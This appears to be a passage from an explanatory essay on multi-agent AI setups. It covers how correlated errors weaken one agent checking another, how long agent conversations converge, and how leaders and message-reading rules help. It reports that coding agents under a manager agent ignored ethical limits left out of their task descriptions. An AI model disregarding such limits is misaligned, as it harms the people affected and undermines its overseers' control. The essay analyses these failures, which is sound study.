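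How much a second opinion helps depends on how often both agents make the same mistake. Suppose that each would accept a bad deal with probability e, and that the correlation between their errors is ρ. The probability that both accept it is

e² + ρe(1 − e)

With e = 0.2, the worker and the manager both accept 4% of bad deals if their errors are independent, 12% if ρ is 0.5, and 20% if ρ is 1. In the last case, the manager catches none of the bad deals that the worker missed. The real correlation between Seymour's and Claudius's errors is unknown, but agents running on the same model can make very similar choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

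Long conversations may make the agents more alike. Petersson suggests that when two of them talk for hours, their own messages crowd out everything else, and both drift back to being helpful assistants. Seymour and Claudius sometimes talked all night and ended up discussing "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually reduced this with firmer prompts.

A manager can also introduce errors. In the software teams that Shen and colleagues studied, a project manager split each job into smaller tasks, and the coding agents tended to ignore ethical limits that their task descriptions left out. A single agent was more likely to consider the whole problem. The finding comes from reading transcripts, so it doesn't show how often the manager's instructions caused the harm.

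A leader may be more useful when agents have conflicting goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested groups in which each agent worked for a different user. When the agents shared a budget, having both a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results, perhaps because someone had to choose between the users' requests. Claudius and Seymour had no such conflict to settle, nor did the agents building the game.

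Paliskara and colleagues tried a different fix for group food orders. They blocked agents from placing an order until the agents had read their messages, which rescued more failed orders than running them again. The same rule could have helped the shop. Backlund recalled that Seymour once told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would handle the purchase. Claudius had already started the checkout, didn't see the message in time and bought the item.
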